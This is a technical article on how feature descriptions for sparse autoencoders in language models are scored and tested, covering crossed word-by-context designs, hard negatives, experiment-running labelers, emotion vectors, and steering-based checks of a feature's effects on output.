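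These results show that an SAE made up largely of word features can have a high average score, so we can't infer from the average alone that an SAE has found features for contexts or activities. They don't show that the descriptions are wrong, since "the word stop" may well be a correct description of a feature in a random network. Heap and colleagues recommend random networks as a routine comparison, and stress that they aren't claiming SAEs find nothing more in trained models.

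*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) instead leaves the language model intact and freezes parts of the SAE at random values. Descriptions of features from one such SAE scored an average of 0.88, compared with 0.90 for a fully trained one, so again a difference in training that ought to matter barely affects the score.

### How repeatable the scores are

A feature's score also depends on details of the test. The finding by van der Ben and colleagues that new random snippets reshuffle the best-scoring features is one example. They measured repeatability with the intraclass correlation:

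ICC = variation between features / (variation between features + variation within the same feature)

An ICC of 1 means every feature keeps its score when the test changes. Values below 0.5 count as poor by convention, and estimates can fall slightly below zero. The table shows results for the two models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B.

| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
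| Corpus | 0.03–0.16 | 0.15–0.41 | 0.02–0.08 |
| Random choice of snippets | below 0 | 0.07–0.18 | 0.16–0.35 |
| Labeler model | 0.44–0.57 | 0.75–0.85 | 0.13–0.30 |
| Wording of the description | 0.86–0.93 | 0.82–0.93 | 0.24–0.27 |

Detection was the most stable score overall. Although fuzzing agreed best with human ratings, it was unreliable even when only the wording of the description changed. This suggests that a description's fuzzing score depends heavily on how the labeler phrases it.

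Low repeatability across corpora is harder to interpret. If "apologies" scores well on letters and badly on chatbot logs, the feature may depend on a context that the description leaves out. The change in score would then be useful evidence of a mistake in the description. But van der Ben and colleagues found large changes even between the Pile and C4, two broad collections that contain a lot of web text. The ten features with the highest simulation scores on one corpus overlapped with the top ten on the other less than random picks would. Differences in subject matter probably can't explain all of the change.

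Better repeatability wouldn't solve the problem with "the word stop". With random inactive snippets, this description would score close to 1 on almost every draw, so its score would be stable but misleading. Van der Ben and colleagues also distinguish consistency from correctness, and they tested only whether scores are consistent, which is necessary for a fair comparison.

### What the scores do measure

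The scores do depend on the descriptions. Chen tested this by also giving the scorer descriptions that belonged to other features. The test used 64-token stretches of ordinary web text, cut so that the strongest activation didn't fall at a predictable position. The main scorer was Jev, a commercial model that chooses among fixed answers. For 49 features, its average simulation score was 0.331 with the real descriptions and 0.013 with the shuffled ones. For Llama 3.1 8B, the scores were 0.194 and 0.019.

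Most of Jev's score came from predicting the right tokens within a snippet. Its scores were lower than on Neuronpedia's snippets, where it averaged 0.478, but they ranked the features similarly (rank correlation 0.73). So Chen's results don't show that shortcuts put features in the wrong order, although a test with one scorer and 49 features could easily miss a partial reordering.

Outscoring a shuffled description is a weak test, however. For the "don't stop" neuron, "the word stop" would easily outscore a description of French cooking. The comparison shows that a description contains relevant information, but a relevant description can still omit half of what must be in the text for the feature to activate.

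Scores also predict performance on a harder task. In Paulo and Belrose's experiment, descriptions with higher detection scores also had higher specificity and higher sensitivity (the share of active cases that the scorer found). A low score is a good reason to distrust a description, and a high one makes it more likely to be useful. But the average specificity of these descriptions was only 80 percent, so even the best of them may be too broad.

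By 2024, EleutherAI had described simulation, detection and fuzzing as biased toward recall, and random inactive snippets as weak evidence of precision. It also asked a language model to write ten new texts from each description. For many descriptions, none of the texts activated the feature. Those descriptions may have omitted a necessary context, or the model may have written poor examples. EleutherAI proposed drawing inactive snippets from similar features, a form of hard negative.

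Dugan and colleagues offer the best evidence that a score threshold has practical value. They asked Gemini to rewrite documents to remove one described property at a time, such as a favorite word. Then they compared the change in the detector's output with the corresponding feature's importance in the detector. For their detector of AI-written peer reviews, built on a model trained for detection, the rank correlation was 0.69 with all features and 0.80 with only those that scored above 0.7. On more varied texts, the correlation rose from 0.54 to 0.62.

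High-scoring descriptions gave the rewriting model better instructions for changing the detector's output. But removing a described property mainly tests recall. Suppose a feature responds only to "don't stop" but is described as responding to "stop". A rewrite that removes every "stop" also removes every "don't stop", so the feature would become inactive as expected even though its description is too broad.

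## Tests that vary the words and the context separately

To find out whether a feature needs a phrase, its context or both, researchers have to change each while keeping the other the same. A test that covers every combination is called a crossed or factorial design. It takes more work than scoring a description on a corpus, but it can include combinations that the corpus lacks.

### A full test for one feature

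This example uses the "I'm sorry, but" feature, and all its numbers are invented.

First, a researcher draws 200 random concordance lines for "sorry" from the chatbot logs that supplied the exemplars and another 200 from a collection of letters, then sorts them by what the writer is doing.

| Context of "sorry" | Chatbot logs | Letters |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing a request | 170 | 20 |
| Apologizing for something that happened | 24 | 150 |
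| Expressing sympathy | 4 | 24 |
| Other, such as "a sorry state" | 2 | 6 |

The counts show which contexts to vary and how common each one is. The lines for "sorry" leave out refusals that don't use the word, so the researcher also reads a random sample of replies that turn down a request.

In step 2, the researcher writes 40 sets of four texts. In each refusal, the researcher puts the sign that a refusal is coming before "sorry", because text after that word can't affect the activation on it.

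| | Refusal | No refusal |
|---|---|---|
| "Sorry" | "You asked to return an opened kettle, which our rules forbid. I'm sorry, but we can't take it back." | "You asked to return an opened kettle, which our rules allow. I'm sorry, but it will take a week." |
| No "sorry" | "You asked to return an opened kettle, which our rules forbid. We can't take it back." | "You asked to return an opened kettle, which our rules allow. It will take a week." |

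The two texts in the top row are the same up to the words "I'm sorry, but", except that one has "forbid" where the other has "allow". Other sets of texts need different requests and different signs of refusal, because otherwise a feature for the word "forbid" would look like a feature for refusals.

In the third step, the researcher runs all 160 texts through the model and records the feature's highest activation in the second sentence of each. Recording only the activation on "sorry" would miss a context feature that is most active on "can't".

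In step 4, the researcher compares each candidate's predictions with the results. The table shows both, and the predictions assume that a fully active feature has a strength of 6.

| | "Sorry" in a refusal (A) | "Sorry" elsewhere (B) | Refusal without "sorry" (C) | Neither (D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word feature | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Context feature | 6 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Word-in-context feature | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
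| Feature for customer-service style | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Measured average | 5.8 | 2.0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Texts with the feature active | 39 of 40 | 22 of 40 | 2 of 40 | 0 of 40 |

Three numbers sum up the measured averages:

effect of the word = ½[(A − C) + (B − D)] = 3.8

effect of the context = ½[(A − B) + (C − D)] = 2.0

interaction = (A − B) − (C − D) = 3.6

The interaction measures how much more the context affects the activation when the word is present. Here, a refusal adds 3.8 to the activation if the text contains "sorry" and only 0.2 if it doesn't. Context would not affect a pure word feature, and a pure word-in-context feature would be inactive on "sorry" outside refusals. The best description is therefore "sorry, especially in refusals".

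An interaction doesn't prove that the combination of word and context adds anything beyond their separate contributions. In the earlier example, "sorry" contributes 3, a refusal contributes 1 and the offset is −2. The sum is 2 with both, 1 with only "sorry", −1 with only a refusal and −2 with neither. The interaction of these sums is zero because the two contributions add up. ReLU turns the negative sums into zero, so the activations are 2, 1, 0 and 0, with an interaction of 1. Researchers who want to know how a feature combines word and context should therefore also look at the sums before ReLU.

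The fifth step is to return to the corpora, because how good a description is depends on how often each combination occurs. Suppose the feature is active on 97.5 percent of the uses of "sorry" in refusals and 55 percent of the others, as in the test. The description "the word sorry" then has a precision of 91 percent in the chatbot logs but only 59 percent in the letters. The description "sorry in a refusal" has a precision of 97.5 percent in both, but among texts that contain "sorry", its recall is 91 percent in the logs and 16 percent in the letters.

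These percentages are rough. With 22 active texts out of 40, the true share could easily be between 40 and 70 percent. The calculation also assumes that plain apologies, condolences and "a sorry state" are active as often as the 40 texts without a refusal.

To check whether a feature responds to customer-service style, the researcher would rewrite every text as a message between friends. This third factor doubles the number of combinations to eight.

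### Why the test needs all four combinations

People who write test texts in the most natural way tend to link wording and meaning without noticing. *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (2026) describes this problem in programs that use the distance between two texts' vectors to judge whether the texts agree. People usually write the opposite of a sentence by inserting a word such as "not" and keeping the rest, but they replace many of the words when they write a sentence that agrees with it. In the resulting test set, a sentence looks more like its opposite than like the sentence that agrees with it.

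The study imitated this habit with ten pairs of sentences that had opposite meanings but shared most of their words, and ten pairs that agreed in meaning but shared few words. In 13 of 18 combinations of program settings and tasks, every opposite pair got a higher similarity score than every agreeing pair. Sets of misleadingly similar sentences don't fix this, because they still leave out sentences that agree in very different words. Similarly, someone asked to write ten apologies and ten refusals would probably put "sorry" in most of the apologies and few of the refusals. Ma, Liang and colleagues tested reasoning features by inserting cue words into ordinary text, but this also covers only the part of the table where the words appear without the activity.

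*Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports a test that comes close to a full crossed design. The feature tested is active on a repeated token if "board" followed that token earlier in the text, so the model can expect "board" again. The feature could have been responding to any such repetition, but when the researchers repeated random text, it was active only where the repetition involved "board".

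The other alternative was that the feature is active whenever the model expects "board". The researchers wrote sentences that lead to the word without any repetition, such as one about a student running her fingernails down a "chalk". The feature was inactive on these but became active when the researchers added the repetition, so it requires both the word and the pattern. The evidence is convincing for this one feature because each alternative led to a clear prediction that failed.

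### Hard negatives

Most researchers take their test texts from a corpus instead of writing them. They can still make the test harder by choosing hard negatives, which are texts that resemble the exemplars but don't activate the feature. In *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025) selected such sentences by similarity. They report that using these sentences refutes wrong descriptions more effectively and exposes biases in existing labeling methods. They think descriptions tend to be too broad and to ignore that one feature can have several meanings.

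*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) looks for texts on which the tested feature is inactive but another feature with a similar direction is active. This resembles McCann's proposal to test descriptions against a feature's nearest neighbors. Each feature gets up to 50 of these texts as well as 50 random inactive ones, so readers can compare a hard score with an easy one. Two language models from different developers test each other's descriptions, so the labeler and the scorer are less likely to misread a phrase in the same way.

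The mix of hard negatives matters as much as their number. Suppose a feature responds to "sorry" only in refusals, and its description is "the word sorry". If half the hard negatives contain "sorry" and the others resemble the exemplars only in being polite letters, balanced accuracy is ½ × (1 + 0.5), or 0.75. A reader might take that score as a sign that the description is mostly right.

Hard negatives also can't show that a description is too narrow. If the feature is active on a blunt refusal, that text isn't a negative, so this part of the test doesn't include it.

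### Tests that don't need a description

A low score can mean that the description is wrong or that the feature itself is erratic. To separate these explanations, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, left out the description:

1. They collected 15 exemplars of each feature, with ten tokens on each side of the active token.
2. GPT-4.1-mini read the exemplars and wrote ten new texts like them.
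3. The feature's sensitivity was the share of these texts on which it was active.

They applied this test to an SAE with a million features for Gemma 2 2B. Most features did well, but among the 1,347 whose descriptions scored at least 0.9, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, and 23 of those had 0.2 or less. These 82 features look clear to a reader, yet are inactive on at least half of the texts that seem to match.

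The new texts might have been poor imitations, so the researchers had people compare them with the exemplars. Of 62 new texts on which the feature was inactive, the raters judged 79 percent indistinguishable from the exemplars and only one unrelated. Real exemplars scored nearly the same, with 83 percent judged indistinguishable. So a feature can depend on something that people don't see in its exemplars.

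In early trials, Tian and colleagues gave the writing model an automatically generated description along with the exemplars. The new texts were less likely to activate the feature than those written from the exemplars alone, apparently because some descriptions were too general.

High sensitivity doesn't show whether a feature responds to a word, a context, or the word only in that context, however. If all 15 exemplars are refusals containing "sorry", the new texts will probably be refusals containing "sorry" too, and all three kinds of feature would be active on them.

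The test also leaves out many features that depend on context. Tian and colleagues kept a feature only if at least 90 percent of its shortened exemplars still activated it. This rule and the requirement for 15 exemplars excluded 79 percent of the features in the million-feature SAE. Average sensitivity fell as SAEs got wider in all seven designs they compared. One known cause is that a general feature, such as one for mathematics, can stay inactive when a more specific one, such as one for algebra, activates instead.

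In intruder detection, people try to pick out the one text that doesn't activate a feature. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, showed participants five marked snippets of 32 tokens, four of which activated the feature. Participants found the intruder 65 percent of the time on average across 56 features of a small model, compared with 20 percent for guessing. With the strongest exemplars, they found it 78 percent of the time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked the features much as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.85. The participants were the researchers themselves, so other readers might do worse.

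A reader who finds the intruder has noticed a pattern, but it may not be the one the feature responds to. If the examples are four refusals containing "sorry" and a recipe, the reader can easily pick out the recipe by noticing either the word or the refusals. The task would be more informative if the intruder were an ordinary apology that contains "sorry" but doesn't activate the feature, because a reader who relied on the word would have to guess.

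Paulo and Belrose also tried a version in which all five snippets activated the feature, but one at a different strength. When four came from the strongest tenth and one from the weakest, Llama 3.1 70B found the odd one 51 percent of the time. Snippets that activate a feature weakly therefore often look different from those that activate it strongly, as they would if a feature responded strongly to "sorry" in a refusal and weakly to "sorry" elsewhere.

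They also compared whole snippets using a small model that turns text into vectors. It could barely distinguish snippets with different activation strengths unless the comparison included the strongest tenth. They suspect that the active tokens differ with strength while the surrounding context stays similar, and that the small model gave too little weight to those tokens. If so, the active tokens carry information about how strongly a feature responds that the general context doesn't.

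### Training a labeler on what activates the feature

He, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SAEExplainer*, use new texts to train the labeler itself. Their labeler reads a feature's direction and learns in three stages:

1. It learns to imitate Neuronpedia's descriptions.
2. For features it hasn't seen, it writes several candidate descriptions. Another model writes texts from each candidate, and the candidate's score is the highest activation that any of its texts produces.
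3. Training makes the labeler favor the best candidate over a plausible one with a lower score. The researchers then repeat the second and third stages once.

On one layer of Gemma 2 9B, 46 percent of the texts written from the trained labeler's descriptions strongly activated the feature. The figure was 40 percent for descriptions by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 21 percent for Neuronpedia's default descriptions.

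One feature in Llama 3.1 8B shows what this feedback can and can't correct. GPT-5 wrote Neuronpedia's description of it, "third-person singular present-tense verbs ending in '-s.'" A sentence about an analyst who "checks the figures" and "signs the report" fits that description, but the feature's activation on it was 0. The trained labeler described the feature as responding to film titles that include the word "Hates". A sentence listing invented titles such as "She Hates Paris" produced an activation of 12.44.

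The description about verbs is clearly too broad. He and colleagues conclude that the feature responds to "Hates" within film titles, but the two texts cover only two of the four combinations:

| | In a film title | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| "Hates" | 12.44 | not reported |
| Another verb ending in "-s" | not reported | 0 |

The feature could respond to "Hates" anywhere, to film titles with a similar verb, or only to "Hates" in a film title. Testing "My brother hates Mondays" and a list with "She Loves Paris" would help distinguish these possibilities. The capital letter may also matter, so the test should include "Hates" at the start of an ordinary sentence.

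The training score also has a weakness, because it uses only the highest activation. Suppose 10 percent of the texts that fit a broad description activate the feature, and the writing model produces ten texts that fit the description. The probability that at least one activates the feature is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 percent. A broad description can therefore score nearly as well as an accurate one by luck.

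### Labelers that run their own experiments

Some labelers also test their hypotheses on new text. *SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gave GPT-5 a feature's ten strongest exemplars and had it form four hypotheses, including at least one about what should not activate the feature. GPT-5 then wrote a text to test each hypothesis, received the measured activation, and accepted, rejected or revised the hypothesis, for as many rounds as it needed up to a limit.

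Neuronpedia described one feature as negative contractions with "n't". The feature was inactive on "won't" and "don't", and SAGE narrowed the description to "can't".

In another case, Neuronpedia described a feature as concerning locks in multithreading, which stop two processes from changing the same data at once. The feature was active on such code in three programming languages, including code that uses the terms "mutex" and "synchronized" instead of "lock". It was not active on "He turned the lock on the door." The word "lock" was neither necessary nor sufficient to activate the feature, so this seems to be a context feature. A labeler that only read snippets with "lock" marked could not have established that.

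Han and colleagues compared SAGE with Neuronpedia on ten features in each of four layers of three models. Averaged over the twelve layers, 59 percent of the texts written from SAGE's descriptions activated the feature strongly, compared with 30 percent for Neuronpedia's. On held-out snippets from the corpus, the average correlation between predicted and real activations was 0.71 for SAGE and 0.64 for Neuronpedia. The gap is much smaller on corpus texts, as one would expect if ordinary scores hide many mistakes. The results for single layers are uncertain, though, because each covers only ten features.

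Success at writing activating texts is a measure of precision, so a labeler can also raise it by being too narrow. "Can't in a complaint about a parcel" would do very well for the "can't" feature. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*, address this with a second group of texts in their labeler, DAFI. A language model writes texts that fit the description and similar texts just outside it. The score is

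2 × a × b / (a + b)

Here a is the share of fitting texts on which the feature is active, and b is the share of outside texts on which it is inactive. For the description "can't in a complaint about a parcel", a might be 1. But the outside texts should include "can't" in other contexts, and the feature would be active on those. If b were 0.3, the score would be 0.46.

| Labeler | Features | Average score | Tokens used per feature |
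|---|---|---|---|
| SAGE | 100 | 78% | 0.8 million |
| DAFI | 100 | 91% | 0.8 million |
| Claude Code, limited budget | 25 | 84% | 3.1 million |
| Claude Code, no limit | 25 | 94% | 13.3 million |

Liu and colleagues gave the same goals to Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose coding agent. DAFI revises a description for up to ten rounds, stopping if it passes thresholds on this same score, and keeps the description from the best round. SAGE is designed for a different goal, so the comparison favors DAFI.

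DAFI can also search for activating words without a corpus, by putting every token in the model's vocabulary into a short template such as "The" followed by the token. This search would quickly find a word feature for "sorry". It wouldn't find a feature for refusals unless the agent chose a template with more context, because "The sorry" contains no request to refuse. Descriptions that started from this search initially scored 73 percent, compared with 82 percent for those that started from Neuronpedia's exemplars. After revision, the scores were 88.5 and 91.4 percent.

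The pass mark also determines what these labelers overlook. The workflow in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) tests a description on 24 texts by default, in four groups: texts that should activate the feature, texts that shouldn't, borderline cases and deliberately misleading ones. The target accuracy is 80 percent. If there were six texts in each group, a description could fail four of the six misleading ones and still pass. The workflow also reports accuracy for each group, and the result for the misleading group is the most relevant to separating words from contexts.

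### Emotion vectors that follow the situation

*Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's study of Claude Sonnet 4.5, has some of the best evidence of features that respond to what a text describes and not just to its wording. The researchers found these features without an SAE. They chose 171 emotion words and had Claude write 1,200 short stories for each, in which a character experiences that emotion. For each emotion, they averaged the model's internal state over each story from the 50th token on, then over all the stories, and subtracted the average across emotions. Finally, they removed the directions along which the internal state varied most in emotionally neutral text.

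The result is one direction, or vector, for each emotion. Each could easily have been a detector of words common in sad or frightening stories. The strongest examples in ordinary documents illustrated the right emotions, but they can't rule this out, because documents like these usually contain the typical words too.

Other tests kept the wording nearly fixed. In one, a user writes "I just took {X} mg of tylenol for my back pain", and only the dose changes. In a variation, the user says they feel great, have no more pain and want more tablets. The vector for "terrified" was more active at 8,000 mg, a life-threatening dose, than at 1,000 mg, although the two messages differ by a single digit and the user expresses no fear. The difference was clearest in later layers, just before Claude replies.

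The researchers also had users describe a marriage as going "really hard" or "really good" lately, followed by identical text about an anniversary party. In early layers, the two versions differed on the "happy" vector mainly at the changed word. In late layers, the difference continued through the identical text, where only the earlier context had changed.

Together with two other experiments, these results fill all four cells of a crossed test:

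| | Situation fits the emotion | Situation doesn't fit |
|---|---|---|
| Emotion word present | "Feeling" the emotion: strongly active | "Not feeling" it: near zero in late layers |
| Emotion word absent | News such as a child's first steps, or a dangerous dose: active | Safe dose: less active |

In late layers, the emotion word therefore seems neither necessary nor sufficient to activate the vectors. In early layers, the vectors were similarly active on an emotion word whether or not "not" came before it, so a description in terms of words would be more accurate there. Karne found no comparable change with depth in SAE features, but measured the overlap of all active features rather than the behavior of directions chosen for one concept.

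The four cells come from different experiments with different texts and points of measurement, so nobody can calculate an interaction from them. The Tylenol test alone can't rule out a response to large numbers, but templates in which a larger number is good news can. The vectors may also include more than emotion. Sofroniew and colleagues found that unrelated properties of a text sometimes affected the vectors, and they expect some influence of the training stories to remain even after the correction.

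### Where these tests can go wrong

Texts written for a test may be unlike anything the model usually processes. The feature's activation on the "Hates" sentence was 12.44, more than four times the highest value in Neuronpedia's records for it, 2.969. He and colleagues count this as a success, but a sentence with three such titles in a row is very unusual, so a description that works on it may fail on ordinary text.

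Sofroniew and colleagues encountered this problem when they trained a classifier to recognize emotions that a character feels but doesn't necessarily show. On new dialogues of the same kinds, it was right 39 to 83 percent of the time, compared with 7 percent for guessing. On natural documents, it was only weakly active, and the passages that activated it most had little emotional content. They suspect it had learned quirks of the generated dialogues. Editing a few words in real concordance lines should introduce fewer such quirks than writing texts from scratch.

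Changing the wording usually changes something else as well. Removing "I'm sorry, but" from a refusal also makes it blunter, so a feature for politeness and a feature for "sorry" would both become less active. Saying "I'm afraid we can't take it back" instead keeps the politeness without the word "sorry". If the feature stays active, "sorry" isn't necessary to activate it. One such replacement isn't enough, though, because "I'm afraid" has its own associations.

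A crossed test also covers only the factors that its designers thought of. Each new yes-or-no factor doubles the number of combinations, so testing a phrase and five properties of its context takes 64 combinations, or 2,560 texts if there are 40 sets. Researchers can vary a few factors systematically and let the rest vary at random from set to set, then look for sets that don't fit the pattern.

Labelers that run experiments miss the same things, because the model that invents the hypotheses often writes the tests too. *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026) partly guards against this. Agents write their own texts, up to 64 per request, to find the feature that best matches a concept, but the benchmark judges their choice on a separate set of texts that they never see.

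Cost prevents researchers from testing every feature this way. It limits even the number of ordinary descriptions. *Activation Oracles* (2025) reports spending roughly $1,000 to obtain about 45,000 good ones, and gives the cost as one reason for not producing more. At DAFI's rate of 0.76 million tokens per feature, testing an SAE with 16,384 features would take about 12 billion tokens, and testing the six million features of the largest Qwen-Scope set would take about 4.5 trillion.

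Much of that work comes from treating each feature separately. Running a text through the model once gives the activation of every feature in an SAE, so the 160 texts about "sorry" could test all the features that respond to the word with almost no extra work. Other phrases would still need their own texts, and someone would have to check that those texts vary only what they should.

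## Whether a feature's effects on output match its description

A feature is active on some texts, and while it is active it changes what the model is likely to write next. A short description such as "apologies" could mean that the feature is active on apologies, that it makes the model apologize, or both. Most labelers see only texts on which the feature is active, so anything their descriptions imply about its effects is a guess.

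Suppose a crossed test shows that the invented feature is active on "I'm sorry, but" in any context. The feature could still affect the model in several ways:

| What the feature makes more likely | What it seems to be for |
|---|---|
| "can't", "unable", "unfortunately" | Introducing a refusal |
| "my mistake", "I should have" | Accepting blame |
| "Dear", "refund", "regards" | Keeping up the style of a business letter |

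"The word sorry" would correctly describe when the feature is active, but the exemplars would be the same whether or not the feature helps the model refuse. Only its effects on output can show that it does. Sinclair similarly defined prosody by what a speaker uses a phrase to do.

Effects can also suggest the wrong inputs, as with Kazei's apology feature, which promotes "Sorry" but was active before refusals without an apology.

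### How researchers measure effects

Researchers can change a feature's activation from f to any value m by moving the model's internal state x along the feature's direction d:

x′ = x + (m − f)d

Ablation sets m to zero, which removes the feature's contribution. Steering usually sets m far above or below the feature's normal activations. If the "sorry" feature has an activation of 2, ablation subtracts 2d, and steering to 20 adds 18d. Researchers then let the model continue from x′ and compare its output with what it would have written without the change.

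A cheaper method, vocabulary projection, doesn't run the model on any text:

w = U · norm(d)

The matrix U turns the model's final internal state into a score for every token, and norm is the rescaling the model applies just before that. The result, w, shows which tokens the direction promotes or suppresses.

Projection skips every layer between the feature and the output, so it works less well for features in early layers. Ablation shows what a feature contributes to the output on a real text, but only where the feature is active. Steering works on any text, but strong steering can put the model in a state it never reaches by itself.

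### Descriptions written from effects

In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) gave labelers evidence about a feature's effects on output instead of exemplars. One method lists the 50 tokens with the highest projected scores and the 50 with the lowest. Another raises the feature on 32 random prompts and lists the tokens whose scores change the most. GPT-4o mini then writes a description from the list.

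They compared these descriptions with ordinary ones on about 12,000 features and neurons from four models, using two tests:

- **Inputs:** Gemini 1.5 Pro reads the description and writes five sentences that should activate the feature and five that shouldn't. The description passes if the average activation is higher on the sentences that should activate it.
- **Effects:** The model continues open-ended prompts such as "I think" with the feature raised, and again with each of two random features raised. GPT-4o mini reads the description and picks the set of texts that matches it. Guessing would succeed a third of the time.

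Descriptions based on exemplars did better on tests of a feature's inputs, while descriptions based on the feature's effects did better on tests of its outputs, in some cases by 15 to 30 percentage points. Labelers given both kinds of evidence did best overall. For Gemma 2, combining them scored 6 to 10 points higher than the best single method on each test.

Even the better descriptions often failed the test of effects. The highest scores were about 66 percent for features of the model's running internal state, and 45 to 50 percent for features of what one part of a layer adds to that state. If the judge recognized a share p of the features and guessed on the rest, its score would be p + (1 − p)/3. It would then have recognized about half the features at a score of 66 percent, and roughly a fifth at 45 to 50 percent. Some failures may come from features with weak effects, and Gur-Arieh and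 colleagues call the test fairly noisy.

The input test is lenient. The description "the word stop" would pass the test for the "don't stop" neuron if just one of the five sentences happened to contain "don't stop".

One of their features shows why both kinds of evidence matter. It is active on sentences about competition in business and finance, and raising it makes the model write about war. Neither fact alone describes it well, but together they suggest expressions such as "trade war" and "bidding war". Gur-Arieh and colleagues then compared the two kinds of description by hand for 100 features, using descriptions that had passed both tests:

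| How the descriptions from exemplars and from projection compare | Share |
|---|---|
| Similar | 41% |
| Each covers a different part of what the feature does | 23% |
| The description from projection is more general | 23% |
| No clear relation | 13% |

Descriptions that failed a test might disagree more often.

A feature's effects on output can also help find text that activates it when it has no exemplars. Using prompts based on the promoted and suppressed tokens, Gur-Arieh and colleagues activated 62 percent of the supposedly dead features of Gemma's running internal state, but only 9 percent of the dead features of the other kind. Most of the successful prompts contained just one token after the marker that starts a text. But lists of tokens are little help with a feature that words can't easily express, such as one for a position in the text.

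### Features that read and features that write

The row of W that activates a feature and the direction d that the feature adds to the internal state can have different meanings. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) measured the two separately on 6,800 features of two Gemma 2 models. A feature's input score is the share of the tokens that activate it most which are also among the 20 tokens it most promotes. Its output score measures how probable the most likely of those 20 becomes when the researchers amplify the feature after the neutral prompt "In my experience,".

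Few features had both high input scores and high output scores. Input scores were high mainly in the first half of the model, and output scores in the last third. A feature active on "primary" had almost no useful effect until the researchers raised it so far that the model wrote "school school school", as if continuing from "primary". A feature that promotes "hair" led the model to write a fluent sentence about a girl with messy hair.

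"School" is a collocate of "primary", and Arad and colleagues found the same pattern in features with high scores on both measures. Raising a feature for "contact" produced "lenses", and raising one for "mission" produced "statement". When they checked this with mutual information, features with high input scores tended to produce words that often occur with the feature's top token. Collocation can therefore mislead people about effects as well as inputs, since a labeler who saw only the output of the "contact" feature might reasonably describe it as "eyewear".

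In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) used the parameters, without any text, to examine both what activates a feature and how it affects output. They compared the row that activates each feature with the model's vectors for input tokens, and the feature's direction with the vectors for output tokens. They counted a feature as semantic if its top ten tokens had similar spellings and similar vectors, and its scores were concentrated on a few tokens.

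By this standard, about a quarter of the features in two Gemma 2 models promote a coherent group of tokens. In Llama 3.1 8B, the share rises from almost none in the early layers to over half in the last. Features that activate on a coherent group of input tokens are common in Llama's early layers and nearly absent after the first third of the layers.

The test requires the promoted words to have similar spellings, so it is a test for word features. A feature that promotes "can't", "unable" and "unfortunately" has a clear purpose, but would probably fail because those words are spelled so differently. The low share of Gemma features that pass therefore doesn't show that most features lack a meaning.

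Liu and Deng also used ablation, removing semantic features on texts that strongly activated them and measuring the change in the score of the token that each feature most promotes. The median change was 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the layer and model, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for other features of similar size. If all other scores stayed the same, a change of 0.8 would alter the token's odds by a factor of 2.2, and a change of 7.1 by a factor of about 1,200. The comparison favors the semantic features, because their directions already point toward the measured token, but it shows that later layers don't cancel the effect.

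Other features mainly affect attention, the mechanism by which a model draws information from earlier tokens. Removing a feature that seemed to control which tokens the model draws on changed attention a median of 43 to 2,161 times as much as removing a matched feature. Such a feature may promote no recognizable words. For example, a feature active on "sorry" could help the model find the request it is about to refuse. Neither exemplars nor a list of promoted tokens would show this.

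### Are wrong descriptions to blame?

Researchers noticed the gap between descriptions and effects before they applied SAEs to large models. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* tested GPT-4's descriptions of neurons by swapping activations between texts. For example, given the prompt "The year after 2023 is", a model should continue with 2024. If certain neurons represent the year, replacing their activations with those from "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to 2001.

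On most tasks, neurons chosen by their descriptions changed the answer about as often as neurons chosen at random. Neurons whose activity closely followed the relevant words did much better, so the problem was at least partly that the descriptions were wrong about which inputs activated the neurons. Even for neurons whose descriptions scored at least 0.8, precision was only 0.64 and recall 0.50. In these experiments, no neuron could change an answer by itself.

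A feature can also closely track something in the input and still have little effect on the output. In an informal experiment in 2026, a developer trained a small Gemma 4 model to take on a personality from scores in its instructions, such as 0.90 for neuroticism. Some features tracked the neuroticism score with correlations of around 0.9, but steering them did little or nothing to the model's personality. None of them were among the 32 features most closely aligned with a direction that did change it, while 11 of those 32 distinguished anxious text from calm text.

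But the neuroticism score in the instructions had little effect on the model's answers. Across 90 test responses, the correlation between that score and the neuroticism in the answer was −0.015. A feature that represents the score could therefore hardly affect the answers either. For refusal, by contrast, 13 of the 32 features most aligned with the steering direction were also good detectors, so the gap between detecting and steering isn't universal.

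In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) tested publicly available SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B. Some features worked well. One described as "mentions of coffee and related terms" was active on coffee words in English, German and Japanese. Raising its activation changed the drink the model named as its favorite from a margarita to coffee.

Other descriptions were wrong, and steering helped to show how:

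| Description | Active on | Effect of lowering the feature |
|---|---|---|
| "references to coffee" | "coff", including in "coffin" | At a funeral, the model wrote "casket" instead of "coffin" |
| "references to exposure to hazards or influential experiences" | "exposure", including in photography | The model explained camera settings without the word "exposure" |

In both cases, the feature's effects on output match the inputs that activate it, but its description matches neither. The description of the "exposure" feature gives contexts where the word often occurs, while the feature seems to respond to the word itself.

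Another feature was described as "references to drinks, particularly wine and coffee". It was active after "cup of" and "drank", even when the drink was poison, but inactive on "coffee" alone. The labeler seems to have named the drinks that usually follow these words and left out the words themselves.

Steering was less predictable in other cases. Raising a tennis feature slightly changed the model's stated favorite sport from baseball to soccer, and only raising it further produced tennis. Steering with a feature for the effects of coffee on health produced coffee at one strength and "a simple cup of hot tea" at a slightly higher one. Raising a pigeon feature made the model name the American robin as an example of a bird.

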